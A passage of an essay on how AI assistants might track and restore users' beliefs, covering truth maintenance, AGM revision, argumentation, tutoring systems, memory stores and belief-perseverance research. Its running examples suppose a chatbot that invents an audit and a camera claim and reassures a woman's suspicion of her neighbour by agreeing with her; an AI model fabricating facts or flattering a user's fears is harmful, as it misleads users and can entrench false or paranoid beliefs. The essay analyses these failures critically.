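- Sound: the belief follows from every environment in the label.
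- Complete: every consistent environment in which the belief holds contains one that is in the label.
- Minimal: no environment in the label contains another.

Let C be the assumption that the chatbot is right about the audit, and A the assumption that the adviser's judgement is sound. If the adviser had her own grounds, the label of "The fund is safe" is {C}, {A}, which means that either assumption is enough to support the belief.

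If she relied on the chatbot, her recommendation supports the belief only if both assumptions hold, which gives the environment {A, C}. But {A, C} contains {C}, so the minimality condition deletes {A, C} and the label is just {C}. The user thinks two people have independently vouched for the fund, but the label shows that the belief depends entirely on the chatbot. This is already visible on Wednesday, before anyone has retracted anything, so an assistant with such a record could tell the user before she invests.

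De Kleer uses the term "nogood" for a set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction. The system removes any environment that contains a nogood from every label. When the chatbot admits its mistake, {C} becomes a nogood, and the label shrinks to {A} if the adviser had her own grounds or becomes empty if she didn't.

Nogoods also let a user put off a decision. Let R be the assumption that the regulator's register is accurate. C and R can't both be true, so {C, R} is a nogood. The system still works out what follows from each separately, and rules out only conclusions that need both. Doyle's program would have to choose one before continuing.

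This flexibility can require a lot of computation, because n assumptions allow up to 2ⁿ environments, or more than a million for 20 assumptions. De Kleer says the system is meant for tasks that require comparing many possibilities, and that getting only a few answers from it takes extra work.

### The same retraction with a rollback

A rollback would restore the snapshot from just before the chatbot spoke. Its effect on the user depends on whether she heard from the chatbot or the adviser first:

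| | Adviser had her own grounds | Adviser relied on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing failed reasons | Still thinks the fund is safe | No view |
| Rollback, chatbot spoke first | No view | No view |
| Rollback, adviser spoke first | Still thinks the fund is safe | Still thinks the fund is safe |

The rollback gives the right result in two of its four cases, and only because of the order in which the user happened to hear things. The worst case is in the bottom right corner, where the snapshot was taken before she asked the chatbot about the fund. That snapshot seems unaffected, but it contains an audit that the chatbot invented and that she heard about through the adviser. She would put her savings into the fund because of that audit.

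Truth maintenance has its own weakness here, because it doesn't distinguish a belief with one reason left from a belief with two. Suppose the user began with even odds that the fund was safe, and that an audit multiplied them by 4 and an independent recommendation by 3. Losing the audit takes her odds from 12:1 to 3:1, and her credence from 0.92 to 0.75. That might be enough to change how much she invests, but "The fund is safe" is labelled "in" both before and after the loss.

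### Whether beliefs need reasons at all

Foundations theories hold that a person should keep a belief only as long as the reasons for it hold. Coherence theories hold that a belief's origin doesn't matter as long as the belief fits with the person's others. Gilbert Harman defended a coherence theory in *Change in View* (1986), as did Gärdenfors in *The dynamics of belief systems*, first published in 1990. Doyle's 1992 paper is a reply to both.

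Harman's best-known objection is that people don't keep track of the reasons for their beliefs. They seldom remember why they came to believe something, and experiments show that they often go on believing it after the evidence has been discredited. So they can't tell when new information undermines an old belief. Doyle replies that a program doesn't have to think like a person to be useful, and that people might prefer one that reasons differently if they do better with it than on their own.

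An assistant could use that reply, because it has the transcript and can remind the user where she got an idea. Harman also thought that people shouldn't try to remember all their justifications. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) quotes his principle that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". Reasons that an assistant stores don't clutter the user's mind. But the reply covers only the user record. Doyle's program computes each belief from its reasons, so a belief goes out when its last reason fails. A user who has forgotten that she trusted the fund because of the audit, however, can accept that there was no audit and still feel sure that the fund is safe.

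Harman also argued that a person may keep any belief unless she has a special reason to give it up, while a foundations theory tells her to drop it as soon as she has no reason for it. Doyle answers that his system can accommodate this by giving every belief p a standing reason:

({}, {"p has been directly challenged"}, p)

With such a reason in place, p stays in until someone challenges it. This is too permissive in the investment example. When the chatbot admits that it made up the audit, nobody has directly challenged the claim that the fund is safe, so that belief would stay in even if the adviser had relied on the chatbot. To avoid this, we would have to count learning that your reasons were false as a challenge, but not forgetting them. That seems right to me as a rule for people, too. Someone who no longer remembers where she learned that Lisbon is in Portugal can go on believing it,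 but someone who finds out that her only source for a belief made it up should stop believing it.

Gärdenfors thinks that keeping track of where beliefs come from is "intellectually extremely costly", and hardly worth it because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle points out that Gärdenfors doesn't compare this effort with what his own theory requires. If no reason contains an "unless", relabelling takes at worst a time proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved. If some reasons do, it can take exponential time, but so can revision with a fixed entrenchment ordering, and Almeida and Casals describe exact AGM revision as infeasible for large applications. Gärdenfors may be right about how rarely justifications are withdrawn for most of what people believe, but someone whose chatbot has been making things up for six weeks has to withdraw many on the same day.

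Gärdenfors's last argument is that an entrenchment ordering already contains the reasons for beliefs. Suppose you believe that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If you stop believing that it is raining, you will also stop believing that Oscar is wearing his hat if "It is raining or Oscar isn't wearing his hat" is more entrenched than "It is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat". In that case, the rain was your reason for believing that he was wearing it. This suggests a general test, which Gärdenfors takes from Spohn, that p is a reason for q if giving up p means giving up q.

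Doyle notes that the test fails when a belief has two independent reasons. In the investment example, the user can give up either the audit or the recommendation and still think the fund safe, so by the test neither is a reason for her belief. Gärdenfors himself acknowledges that the test also allows beliefs to be reasons for each other.

Gärdenfors and Doyle left open how the coherence and foundations theories are related mathematically. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proves that they are equivalent. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) argues that AGM can't tenably be read as a coherence theory, because a logically closed belief set doesn't distinguish derived beliefs from the beliefs they derive from.

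Given the equivalence, the designer of an assistant can choose on practical grounds whether to store reasons or an entrenchment ordering. Doyle argues that reasons are easier to supply, because each new inference is itself a reason, whereas an ordering may need rearranging in complicated ways. Reasons are also easier for an assistant to record. It can log that it told the user about an audit and that she then called the fund safe, but her messages don't contain an entrenchment ordering.

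### Bringing a belief back

When an assistant retracted its false claim about a medicine, the user didn't regain her trust in her doctor, because the revision that added the claim had deleted that trust. Da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata (2011), in *Changing One's Mind*, avoid such losses by never deleting an argument. New arguments can attack old ones, and an old argument becomes acceptable again if something defeats its attacker, which they call reinstatement. Recovery, by contrast, brings a belief back only when the person accepts again what she had given up.

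Each argument has a degree of acceptability α between 0 and 1:

α(A) = min{τ(A), 1 − max α(B)}

Here τ(A) is how much the person trusts the most trusted source of A, and the maximum runs over all arguments B that attack A. An argument's acceptability therefore never exceeds the person's trust in its most trusted source, and a strong attack lowers it further.

In the paper's example, a judge presumes that John is innocent unless he killed Mary. One witness says he saw John kill her. Another says John was with him at the theatre when she was killed. The coroner says Mary died before the show began. The judge trusts both witnesses completely, but trusts the coroner only to degree 0.3 because he is nearly always drunk. The theatre alibi has acceptability 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, the eyewitness's argument 0.3, and the argument for John's innocence 0.7. When the judge learns that the eyewitness had been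 in love with Mary and lost her because of John, his trust in that witness drops to 0.2, and the acceptability of the argument for innocence rises to 0.8.

The same formula can be applied to the fund. The user's argument is that a qualified adviser recommends it, and she trusts the adviser to degree 0.9. The chatbot then claims that the adviser has lost her licence and so isn't qualified. Later it says that it had confused her with someone else of the same name. How much of the original argument comes back depends on how far the user trusts the chatbot:

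| Trust in the chatbot | Before the false claim | After the false claim | After the retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If she trusts the chatbot to degree 0.5 or less, its retraction repairs none of the damage done by the false claim. A source she trusts completely, such as the licensing body, would restore the argument to 0.9 in every row. An assistant that has lost a user's trust may therefore do better to refer her to someone else than to correct itself.

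Da Costa Pereira and colleagues don't say where the degrees of trust come from, and leave that to a separate part of the system. They also note that a belief can return without the rest of the earlier state, and cite experiments in which people regained only part of their confidence in an argument after someone defeated the attack on it.

### Choices the record leaves open

A truth maintenance system can show that the chatbot and the register can't both be right about the audit, but not which to give up. De Kleer leaves such choices to the program or person using the system. Doyle lists some considerations that might help, such as how recent a belief is, how long it has stood, how probable it is, and how much authority its source has. These can conflict, as when the register has more authority than the chatbot but its entry may be a year old. Doyle and Michael Wellman showed that combining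 such considerations into one ordering is a form of the problem of combining voters' preferences, so by Arrow's theorem no method can do it while meeting a few reasonable conditions.

The designer also has to decide how much each assumption covers. If the record contains a single assumption that the chatbot is reliable, the discovery that it invented one audit will lead the assistant to withdraw everything the chatbot told the user, including what was true. If each statement has its own assumption, the assistant will keep the chatbot's other statements, although the user now has good reason to doubt them.

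A system will also go wrong if it logs each of the chatbot's evening reassurances about the neighbour as a new premise, because it will then credit the woman with dozens of independent reasons for her suspicion. If the chatbot agreed because she had just voiced the suspicion, her argument is circular and gives the suspicion no support. The wording of a reply doesn't reveal whether the chatbot had independent grounds, so the system needs a record of why it agreed.

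Even an accurate log of the conversation may not contain the user's real reasons. She may trust the fund because her brother, whom she never mentioned, has invested in it for years. When the chatbot retracts the audit and the adviser turns out to have relied on it, the record marks her belief as unsupported, and an assistant that acted on this would urge her to give up a belief whose actual basis it never examined. The opposite mistake is also possible. If she ignored the adviser and only the audit persuaded her, the record will keep marking her belief as supported by the adviser's recommendation.

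## What an assistant can know about a user's beliefs

The user with the property fund never mentioned her brother, so even an accurate log of her conversation gave a false picture of her reasons. A user's beliefs are no easier to infer. A snapshot requires a credence to save, and minimal change requires a belief set and an ordering. Reversing a revision requires knowing how firmly the user held the belief before hearing the false claim, and truth maintenance requires the user's reasons. The theories assume all of this information is available, but an assistant has only what the user types.

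### Saying and believing

Suppose the woman writes, "So he's been watching me this whole time." She may have concluded this, or she may be asking whether the assistant agrees, making fun of her own worry, or trying out a line for a short story that she and the assistant began an hour ago. She is stating a belief only in the first case. Context often shows which she means, but not always, since people can also use a story about a neighbour who spies to think about a real one.

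Even sincere statements reveal little about how firmly someone believes something. If the woman voiced her opinions in proportion to her credence, like the simulated user of Chandra and colleagues, an assistant could estimate it by counting her messages. If seven out of ten say that the neighbour is spying, a 95% confidence interval for her credence runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. Belief Versioning reacts to changes of 0.01 per turn. The assistant would need 2,100 messages to estimate a credence of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.01, and her credence would have to stay constant throughout. Real people say more than yes or no, so a good listener could do better. But even though Beaumaster and Schrater's program reads the credence directly from the simulated user, it told the two types of user apart only 55.5% of the time.

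The assistant could ask the woman, "How sure are you, from 0 to 100, that your neighbour is watching you?", but asking can change what she believes. If she has no settled view, she has to form one to reply, and may then stick to it to avoid seeming inconsistent. She may also take the question as a sign that the assistant finds her suspicion plausible enough to ask about. If the assistant asks every evening, it will remind her of the neighbour on evenings when she wouldn't have thought of him.

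Asking fewer questions would reduce this effect. *Polynomial-time Updates of Epistemic States in a Fragment of Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation* (2019) describes a program that asks a user only about the arguments nobody has attacked, and calculates her belief in the others from assumptions about how she reasons. One assumption is that her belief in an argument equals 1 minus her average belief in the arguments against it. Suppose the two arguments against the spying are that the neighbour works nights, which she believes to degree 0.9, and that the camera points at his own porch, which she believes to degree 0.5. Her average belief in these is 0.7, so her belief that he is spying should be 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

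The result depends heavily on the constraint. If she goes by only the stronger objection, the answer is 0.1, and if she thinks the night shifts are a cover story, they may not count against the spying at all. The assistant now asks two questions instead of three, but the designer's choice of constraint partly determines the third answer.

### Lessons from tutoring programs

Designers of tutoring programs faced these problems around 1990, with some advantages that a general assistant lacks. A tutoring program has the right answers, covers a limited subject, and can test the student.

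*Backward Model Tracing* (Fum, Giangrandi and Tasso, 1990) describes a program that taught English verbs to Italian students. If a student wrote "is studyed" instead of "has studied", the program worked backwards from the answer to the rules that could have produced it. In this case it found that the student had used "to be" in place of "to have", a common mistake among Italians, and had added "ed" without changing the "y". When its catalogue of typical errors contained no explanation, it made up a new faulty rule by altering a correct one.

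Several explanations often fit the same error. A student who writes "has studied" where the past perfect belongs may have conjugated the verb correctly but chosen the wrong tense or misunderstood the order of events in the sentence. The program kept the rival explanations in a truth maintenance system and dropped those that later evidence ruled out. All of this depended on students going through the same steps as the program's model of an expert, which Fum and colleagues admit beginners often don't. No such expert model exists for the woman's thinking about her neighbour.

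*Revising Deductive Knowledge and Stereotypical Knowledge in a Student Model* (Huang, McCalla and colleagues, 1991) describes another program. When new observations contradicted old ones, it looked for the smallest sets of beliefs about the student whose removal would restore consistency. In choosing among these sets, it gave priority to keeping general rules, such as "anyone who can subtract can add", and to keeping newer observations over older ones. In one example, the tutor knows for certain one day that a student can't log in to the computer, and sees the next day that she can. The program deletes the first belief.

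This deletion makes sense for a tutor, which mainly needs to know what the student can do today. But the tutor would make the same deletion if it had misjudged her and she had been able to log in all along. An assistant that restores earlier belief states has to know whether the user's belief changed or its old record was wrong, because in the second case the snapshot contains a belief the user never held.

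There are further possibilities. Kono, Ikeda and Mizoguchi (1992) distinguish students who change their minds from students who hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. Vassileva, in *A Three-Dimensional Perspective on the Current Trends in Student Modelling*, likewise observes that students seem able to reason with conflicting beliefs in different frames of mind. So if the woman writes "He's definitely watching me" in week two and "He's probably just a night owl" in week three, her assistant has at least four explanations to choose from:

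| What happened | Was the week-two entry right? | What the record should say in week three |
|---|---|---|
| She changed her mind | Yes | He is probably a night owl |
| She was joking in week two | No | He is probably a night owl, and she never thought otherwise |
| She believes each at different times of day | Only in part | Both, with the circumstances |
| She wanted to end the discussion in week three | Yes | He is watching her |

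A rule that gives priority to the newest message gets her current belief right in the first two rows. The first is the only row in which a rollback to week two would restore something she had believed.

Evidence about a user's beliefs differs in reliability as well as in date. *An Endorsement-Based Approach to Student Modeling for Planner-Controlled Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Murray, 1991) ranks the evidence about a student by reliability. A consistent trend in test results comes first, followed by a student's statement that he doesn't know something. A student's claim that he does know something ranks well below that, but above his answer to any single question.

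Murray adopted this ranking after an earlier tutor failed. For each concept, that tutor stored a number for its confidence that the student had learned it, and compared the numbers with three thresholds to decide when to change the lesson plan. It missed necessary changes with cautious settings and made unnecessary ones with bolder settings. Beaumaster and Schrater's triggers also compare numbers with fixed thresholds, so they may well have the same problem with real users.

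Murray's newer program has its own weakness, which an assistant could easily share. In his example, a student says he understands a type of hydraulic valve, then gets two out of three questions about it wrong. After the tutor explains the valves again, the program discards the wrong answers as out of date and concludes that he understands, without asking him anything else. Murray notes that the designer could require another test first. An assistant that retracted its claim about the camera and then logged "no longer believes the camera records sound" would likewise be assuming that the user had accepted what it told her.

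### Filling in the gaps

Both tutors and assistants can easily assume things they haven't observed. Huang and colleagues' program sorts students into levels for each part of a subject, and records them as knowing whatever students at that level usually know. In the paper's example about the programming language Lisp, the program promotes a student to "expert" in recursion after three new observations, even though one of them is that she does *not* know a certain concept. The promotion spreads to neighbouring areas, and the program then records that she knows loops and local variables, which nobody had tested.

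*Nonmonotonic Model Inference* (Ikeda, Kono and Mizoguchi, 1993) describes a program designed to avoid tiring good students with questions. Where its model of a student seems reliable, the program predicts her answer and uses that in place of a real one. It can withdraw these predictions later, and they do little harm in a geography lesson. They would be more worrying in a record of someone's suspicions. An assistant might classify a user as a conspiracy theorist because of what she says about her neighbour, then credit her with views about vaccines that she has never expressed. A snapshot of that record would look just as detailed as one based on her own statements.

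### Following a belief through a conversation

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to follow people's credences through a dialogue. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5 then argued for the other side, and in most of the experiments participants gave a new rating after each of its messages. The paper analyses 255 such conversations.

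The researchers grouped the participants by how their ratings moved. One group of 44 people shifted by only 4 points on average. Another group of 40 shifted by 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. An assistant that measured the second group halfway through would have overestimated how far the conversation had moved them, and could have mistaken the drift back for the effect of its own intervention.

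Participants reported the ratings themselves, so the ratings have the weaknesses of any answer to a direct question. Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can change behaviour and may encourage people to keep their answers consistent. Some of the 44 may have changed their beliefs more than they reported.

The researchers also built a program that simulates how a person responds to persuasion. It represents the person's beliefs as a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which a change to one affects the others. A belief that short videos damage attention, for instance, supports the belief that social media make people stupid. For each message from the persuader, the program does three things:

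1. A language model splits the message into separate claims and notes which beliefs each claim bears on.
2. The program nudges the probabilities of those beliefs, by an amount that depends on how relevant the claim is and on whether this person responds more to logic, emotion or authority.
3. A language model writes the person's reply.

To find out whether the program could match particular people, the researchers asked 76 participants about several related beliefs before and after a conversation on one topic. They gave the simulator similar starting beliefs and compared where it ended up with where the real people did:

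| Predictor | Average error (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.143 |
| Language model that also sees the network | 0.145 |
| Language model alone | 0.145 |
| Another person with similar starting beliefs | 0.151 |

The gaps are tiny, and Moore and colleagues treat the result as a pilot. The size of the errors matters more for an assistant. Belief Versioning uses a tolerance of 0.05 to decide whether a user is resisting. These errors are nearly three times as large, although the two aren't strictly comparable because the errors average over several beliefs. The simulator also had an advantage, because the researchers gave it its starting beliefs and it didn't have to infer them from what anyone had said.

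A simulation can be convincing without being accurate about anyone in particular. A language model rated how human the conversations seemed, giving the Bayesian network 81 out of 100, real participants 80, and the ordinary language model 65. But the network was hardly better than the ordinary model at predicting individuals.

A language model asked to imagine how a user would react may overestimate the effect of repetition. In one test, the persuader only repeated each turn that a claim was true, or that it was false. Arguments from GPT-5 had left one simulated person's belief at 0.03, but repetition moved it to 0.92. On average, the ordinary language models moved more in response to repetition than to arguments, while the Bayesian network moved more in response to arguments. An assistant that relied on such a language model might conclude that flatly telling a user "Your neighbour isn't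 spying on you" had changed their mind.

### Tests with a known answer

To score a model on what somebody believes, researchers need to know what that person actually believes, so they usually write the beliefs themselves. *BeliefShift* (2026) contains 2,400 simulated histories, each 10 to 50 conversations long, about topics such as health and politics. It tests whether a model can keep up with a user's changing views, and whether the model is adapting to a real change of mind or just drifting along with the user. That distinction is the right one to test in an assistant meant to catch delusional spirals.

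*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) uses dialogues between two language models. The researchers decide in advance when a speaker will change a belief, and instruct it to state the new belief in an inner monologue and signal the change aloud with a set phrase. This makes the correct answer certain, but the task is easier than tracking a real person's beliefs. People often change their minds without saying so, sometimes without noticing, and they leave no record of their private thoughts.

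Models have had trouble even when all the evidence is explicit and they don't have to infer anyone's beliefs. In Xu, Xu and colleagues' *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026), a model gets examples of number triples that do or don't follow a hidden rule, and has to list which candidate rules remain possible. Later it may be told that one example was mislabelled. It should then restore any rules it had excluded only because of that example, which is a simple case of selective removal.

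Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with downloadable weights, failed this step in 60% of cases. Adding irrelevant remarks, such as an appeal to authority or praise for the model's last answer, misled it in 84% of cases. The scoring is strict, since one failure in several attempts counts as failing the case. Training on similar puzzles reduced the two figures to 8% and 19%, so the weakness seems fixable, at least where a program can check every answer. A program can't check a model's guesses about the woman's credence, and none of these tests measures how well a model can infer a real person's starting beliefs from ordinary chat.

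### Memories built on belief revision

An assistant has to store what it infers. Kumiho, the system behind the example of the design client who came to prefer cool tones, is the most explicit attempt to build such a store on belief revision theory. Park's paper about Kumiho comes from the company that offers it as a cloud service.

Kumiho stores each belief as a series of revisions that nobody can alter. A movable tag marks the current revision, and a search returns older ones only on request. Letta, a rival that stores memories as text files in git, can detect conflicting edits to the same file. But according to Park, it can't list the other files that depended on the old version, whereas Kumiho can find such dependents through its stored links.

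Park proves that the system satisfies the AGM revision postulates of Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality. Closure doesn't apply because the system works with belief bases. The system also satisfies Relevance and the weaker Core-Retainment, both of which prevent it from losing beliefs needlessly. Whether it satisfies the two supplementary postulates remains open. The proofs cover a deliberately simple logic of statements like "client – prefers – cool tones". The software passed all 49 of Park's test scenarios.

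Park's system gives up the Recovery postulate, which says that removing a belief and then adding it back restores every belief lost with it. Suppose an assistant drops the belief that Cleopatra had a child, and with it the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter. Under Recovery, learning again that she had a child would bring back both the son and the daughter. Park argues that the system doesn't need this rule because it keeps every old revision permanently and can return to any of them.

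These guarantees apply only once an entry is in the store. If the assistant takes the woman's joke for a belief, the Success postulate guarantees that the system will accept it, and the system will then remove whatever contradicts it. Good recall doesn't prevent this mistake. LoCoMo-Plus tests whether an assistant remembers earlier remarks that bear on a later request, so a system could get full marks and still mistake jokes for beliefs. Kumiho scored 93.3% on it, and in the mid-80s when the test's creators ran the system themselves. The best published alternative scored 45.7%.

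Rolling back in Kumiho moves a tag, which changes the record but not how certain the woman is about her neighbour. The system's list of dependent conclusions also contains only entries in its own store, so it might include the assistant's advice to keep her curtains closed, but it won't include her decision to stop speaking to him unless she mentioned it.

### Old entries that still steer the answers

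Moving the tag may not change how the assistant behaves. *Operative Contexts* distinguishes stored memory from the information that actually guides an agent's answers, and the two can differ. Suppose the woman has stopped suspecting her neighbour, and the assistant has updated that entry. A summary from week five may still describe her as "anxious about home security", so when she asks for a holiday packing list, the assistant suggests a hidden camera for the hallway. She can't see why, and the suggestion might revive the suspicion she had dropped.

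*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) addresses failures in which an answer still depends on outdated information after the memory has changed. It repairs the response, and presents this as effective in the settings it studied, not as a general method for updating memory. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) address the problem before the assistant answers. Their benchmark has 400 scenarios in which something about the user has changed. Their system explicitly identifies outdated entries, archives them, and restricts what the assistant can read when it answers.

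A system that updates too readily can cause the opposite problem. Chao and colleagues warn that incorrect updates may lead an assistant to overrule preferences the user still has. If the woman tells her assistant that she no longer worries about the neighbour, it might wrongly infer that she cares less about privacy and stop mentioning it. Letting her see and correct the information behind an answer, as *Operative Contexts* proposes, would help with both kinds of error. But she would still have to notice that an answer was odd, and she might not see anything odd in the packing list.

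### The privacy cost

An assistant has to know more about a person to get better at restoring their beliefs. For the woman, a record good enough for both rollback and selective removal would describe her fears over six weeks and show which arguments work on her. An employer, an abusive partner or a court might want to read it, and someone could use it to manipulate her. Chao and colleagues mention persistent profiles and the inference of sensitive attributes as possible misuses of better memory.

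Such a diary also covers people who never used the assistant. Even if the woman agreed to the record, the neighbour didn't agree to be listed in it as a suspected spy, with his working hours and the times his lights come on.

A user's privacy depends partly on where the data is stored. Kumiho keeps the raw conversations on the user's own storage, which Park presents as an advantage over systems that process everything on a server. But the central store of summaries and links is a cloud service, and a line such as "believes neighbour is spying; certain since week six" is more revealing than most of the chat it came from and much easier to search. The dashboard that lets people check what an agent remembers also lets the operator read it. Because revisions are permanent, moving a tag hides an old belief without deleting it. A user who is embarrassed about what she believed in March may want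 it deleted, but the assistant's ability to restore or repair her beliefs depends on keeping it.

An assistant that only corrects its own mistakes could keep much less: a list of the false statements it made and when it made them. These are in its half of the transcript, so it doesn't have to infer them, and the list reveals less about the woman than a record of her credences would. With this list, the assistant can tell her in week six that it made up the claim about the camera. It wouldn't know whether she ever believed the claim or what she thought before she heard it, so she would have to work out for herself which of her beliefs to revise.

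## Whether people's beliefs can be put back

Suppose the assistant does tell the woman in week six that it made up the claim about the camera. The formal theories are about what she ought to give up as a result, but finding out what she would actually give up takes experiments. Psychologists have been running relevant ones for fifty years.

### How people repair a contradiction

In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) tested whether people change their beliefs as little as possible. They gave participants small sets of beliefs and then contradicted them. In one problem, participants were told that worried people find it difficult to concentrate and that a certain person is worried, and then that she can concentrate perfectly well. Giving up either the general rule or the belief that she is worried would restore consistency.

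In the first experiment, 62 people each explained nine such contradictions. About 83% of the explanations that the researchers could classify changed or rejected a general rule, for instance by saying that some people cope well with worry. In the second experiment, 60 other people received an explanation of this kind from a supposedly trustworthy source, then chose which beliefs to keep, drop or alter. Of their revisions, 86% were "non-minimal", mostly meaning that people had changed a rule rather than a fact. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024) reports 92% for a similar experiment, with an average of 1.88 changed beliefs.

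These percentages don't show that people violate AGM. Vasileiou and colleagues call changing a rule non-minimal because a rule covers more cases than a fact, but they acknowledge that the standard theory of belief bases allows changing either. Their third experiment is better evidence. They replaced each general rule with four statements about particular people and counted the statements that 60 new participants changed. About 67% of the revisions went further than consistency required. Participants made 2.14 changes on average in the simplest problems, where one was enough, and 3.81 in the hardest, where at most two were necessary.

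Even these extra changes may be reasonable, because the explanation may justify a larger revision than the contradiction requires. Someone who learns that people with good coping strategies can concentrate while worried has some reason to doubt all four statements, including those about people who haven't proved to be exceptions. The participants were reasoning about invented people in a single session, and the researchers designed the tasks so that everyone would accept the new information. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a real user would believe a correction.

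These findings suggest that an assistant will make mistakes if it predicts that people will change their beliefs as little as possible. For example, a user may trust her doctor and infer that her medicine is safe. If an assistant persuades her that the medicine is unsafe, she may still trust the doctor but decide that even good doctors prescribe unsafe medicines when their knowledge is out of date. That explanation also applies to her other prescriptions, so she may stop taking those too, while the assistant predicts that she will doubt only one. Vasileiou and colleagues recommend that systems that model people should allow for revisions guided by explanations. An assistant could start by asking the user how she explains what she has just learned.

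### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

A truth maintenance system withdraws a belief when the last reason for it fails. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) tested whether people do something similar, using 60 schoolgirls and 144 female students. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received false scores. The researchers then explained that they had fixed the scores in advance. Participants understood and accepted this, but those given high scores still rated their own ability more highly than those given low scores did.

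In the second experiment, observers who watched both the test and the explanation also kept their first impressions. Participants generally gave up their mistaken views of themselves after a fuller debriefing, in which Ross and colleagues told them that false impressions tend to persist in this way.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, traced part of the effect to the explanations people come up with. Sixty Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not. For half the students, the cases suggested that risk-takers make better firefighters, and for the other half, the opposite. Some students wrote down why this might be so. The researchers then told most of them that both cases were fictitious, and asked everyone how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on new test questions. The table gives the average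 difference in percentage points. Positive numbers mean students expected good firefighters to take more risks.

| | Cases favoured risk-takers | Cases favoured the cautious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told that the cases were fictitious | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Told, after writing an explanation | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Told, without writing an explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

Among students who had written an explanation, 84% of the original gap remained, and among the rest, 45% did. These last two gaps would be close to zero if students had dropped their beliefs along with the evidence. An earlier experiment with 70 students included a control group who never saw either outcome and gave an average answer of 19.4. After the debriefing, the two misled groups averaged 31.7 and −5.5, so one was still above the control group and the other still below it. Each cell of the table covers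 only ten students, and everyone answered within the same session.

The students could describe the debriefing accurately and didn't doubt it, but they thought it had little to do with whether risk-takers make better firefighters. By then, the answer seemed obvious to them. One told the researchers that the study would fail because nobody could ever be convinced of the opposite.

A truth maintenance system that had recorded only the two cases would drop the belief once they were withdrawn. But a student who has pictured a brave firefighter running into a burning building now has a second reason for her belief, one that doesn't depend on the cases. If that reason were recorded too, Doyle's program would keep the belief, as she does. Each student was still irrational in considering only the explanation that the fictitious cases had led her to look for. It is just as easy to explain why reckless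 firefighters fail, and a student who had both explanations in mind should have had no firm view.

The woman has had six weeks to think of reasons why her neighbour would spy on her. Perhaps he is lonely, or still angry about the hedge. When the assistant retracts its claim about the camera, these reasons will still seem plausible, and unless she mentioned them, the assistant will have no record of them.

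A retraction may work better when combined with another remedy. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, misinformed 251 participants, retracted the misinformation, and then tried three remedies. They had recorded participants' initial opinions, so they could check how closely each remedy restored those opinions. Teaching participants about the bias had a medium effect, as did asking them to write down why the opposite might be true. Giving them a ready-made case for the other side had a very large effect.

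An assistant can't honestly use the most effective of these remedies without evidence that the neighbour is innocent. It could still ask the woman to think of harmless reasons for his lights to be on at three in the morning, to help her suspend judgement without telling her what to conclude.

### What corrections leave behind

Psychologists call a similar effect "continued influence", in which people keep relying on misinformation after it has been corrected. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* describes the standard experiment. One group reads material that contains a false statement and later reads a correction, while a control group reads the same material without the statement. The corrected group's views typically move towards the control group's but don't fully match them.

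Researchers usually express such effects as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis covering 6,878 participants, put the effect of corrections at 1.14 to 1.33 and the persistence of misinformation after correction at 0.75 to 1.06. So corrections worked well, but a lot of misinformation persisted. More of it persisted when people had thought of their own reasons for it, which fits the firefighter results.

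A recent dispute concerned the difference between these two measures. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded from 75 studies that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were, on average, unsuccessful. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected that this null result (d = 0.11) came from pooling two kinds of effect. One compares corrected people with people who are still misinformed, and the other with people who were never misinformed. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín gave the first effect as d = 0.39 and said that they had pooled the two deliberately. They had counted the persistence of misinformation as negative, so a total of zero would mean that corrections remove about as much of its effect as they leave.

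The relevant figure for a fact-checker deciding whether to publish a correction is 0.39, which favours publishing. An assistant trying to restore a belief also needs persistence to be near zero, and a pooled effect of 0.11 suggests that it often isn't. We can't conclude from the pooled figure that corrections take people halfway back, because only 28% of the experiments measured both effects.

Some debriefings come much closer to restoring the original state. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers had led 52% of participants to believe in an invented event from their own past. Right after the debriefing, 6.8% still believed in it, and three days later 8% of the 101 who replied did. False memories of the event faded more slowly, from 13.8% of participants before the debriefing to 11% right after it and 6% three days later. *Debriefing works* reports a follow-up one week after a fake-news study.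 Participants believed the debunked stories less than before, and less than fake stories they were seeing for the first time, although some still "remembered" events they no longer thought had happened.

One possible reason for the difference is that a belief in an invented childhood event has a single source, so nothing supports it once the researchers withdraw that source. People can still find support for a theory about firefighters in films about fires. The woman's suspicion is probably more like the theory, because the camera, the curtains and the lights are all real.

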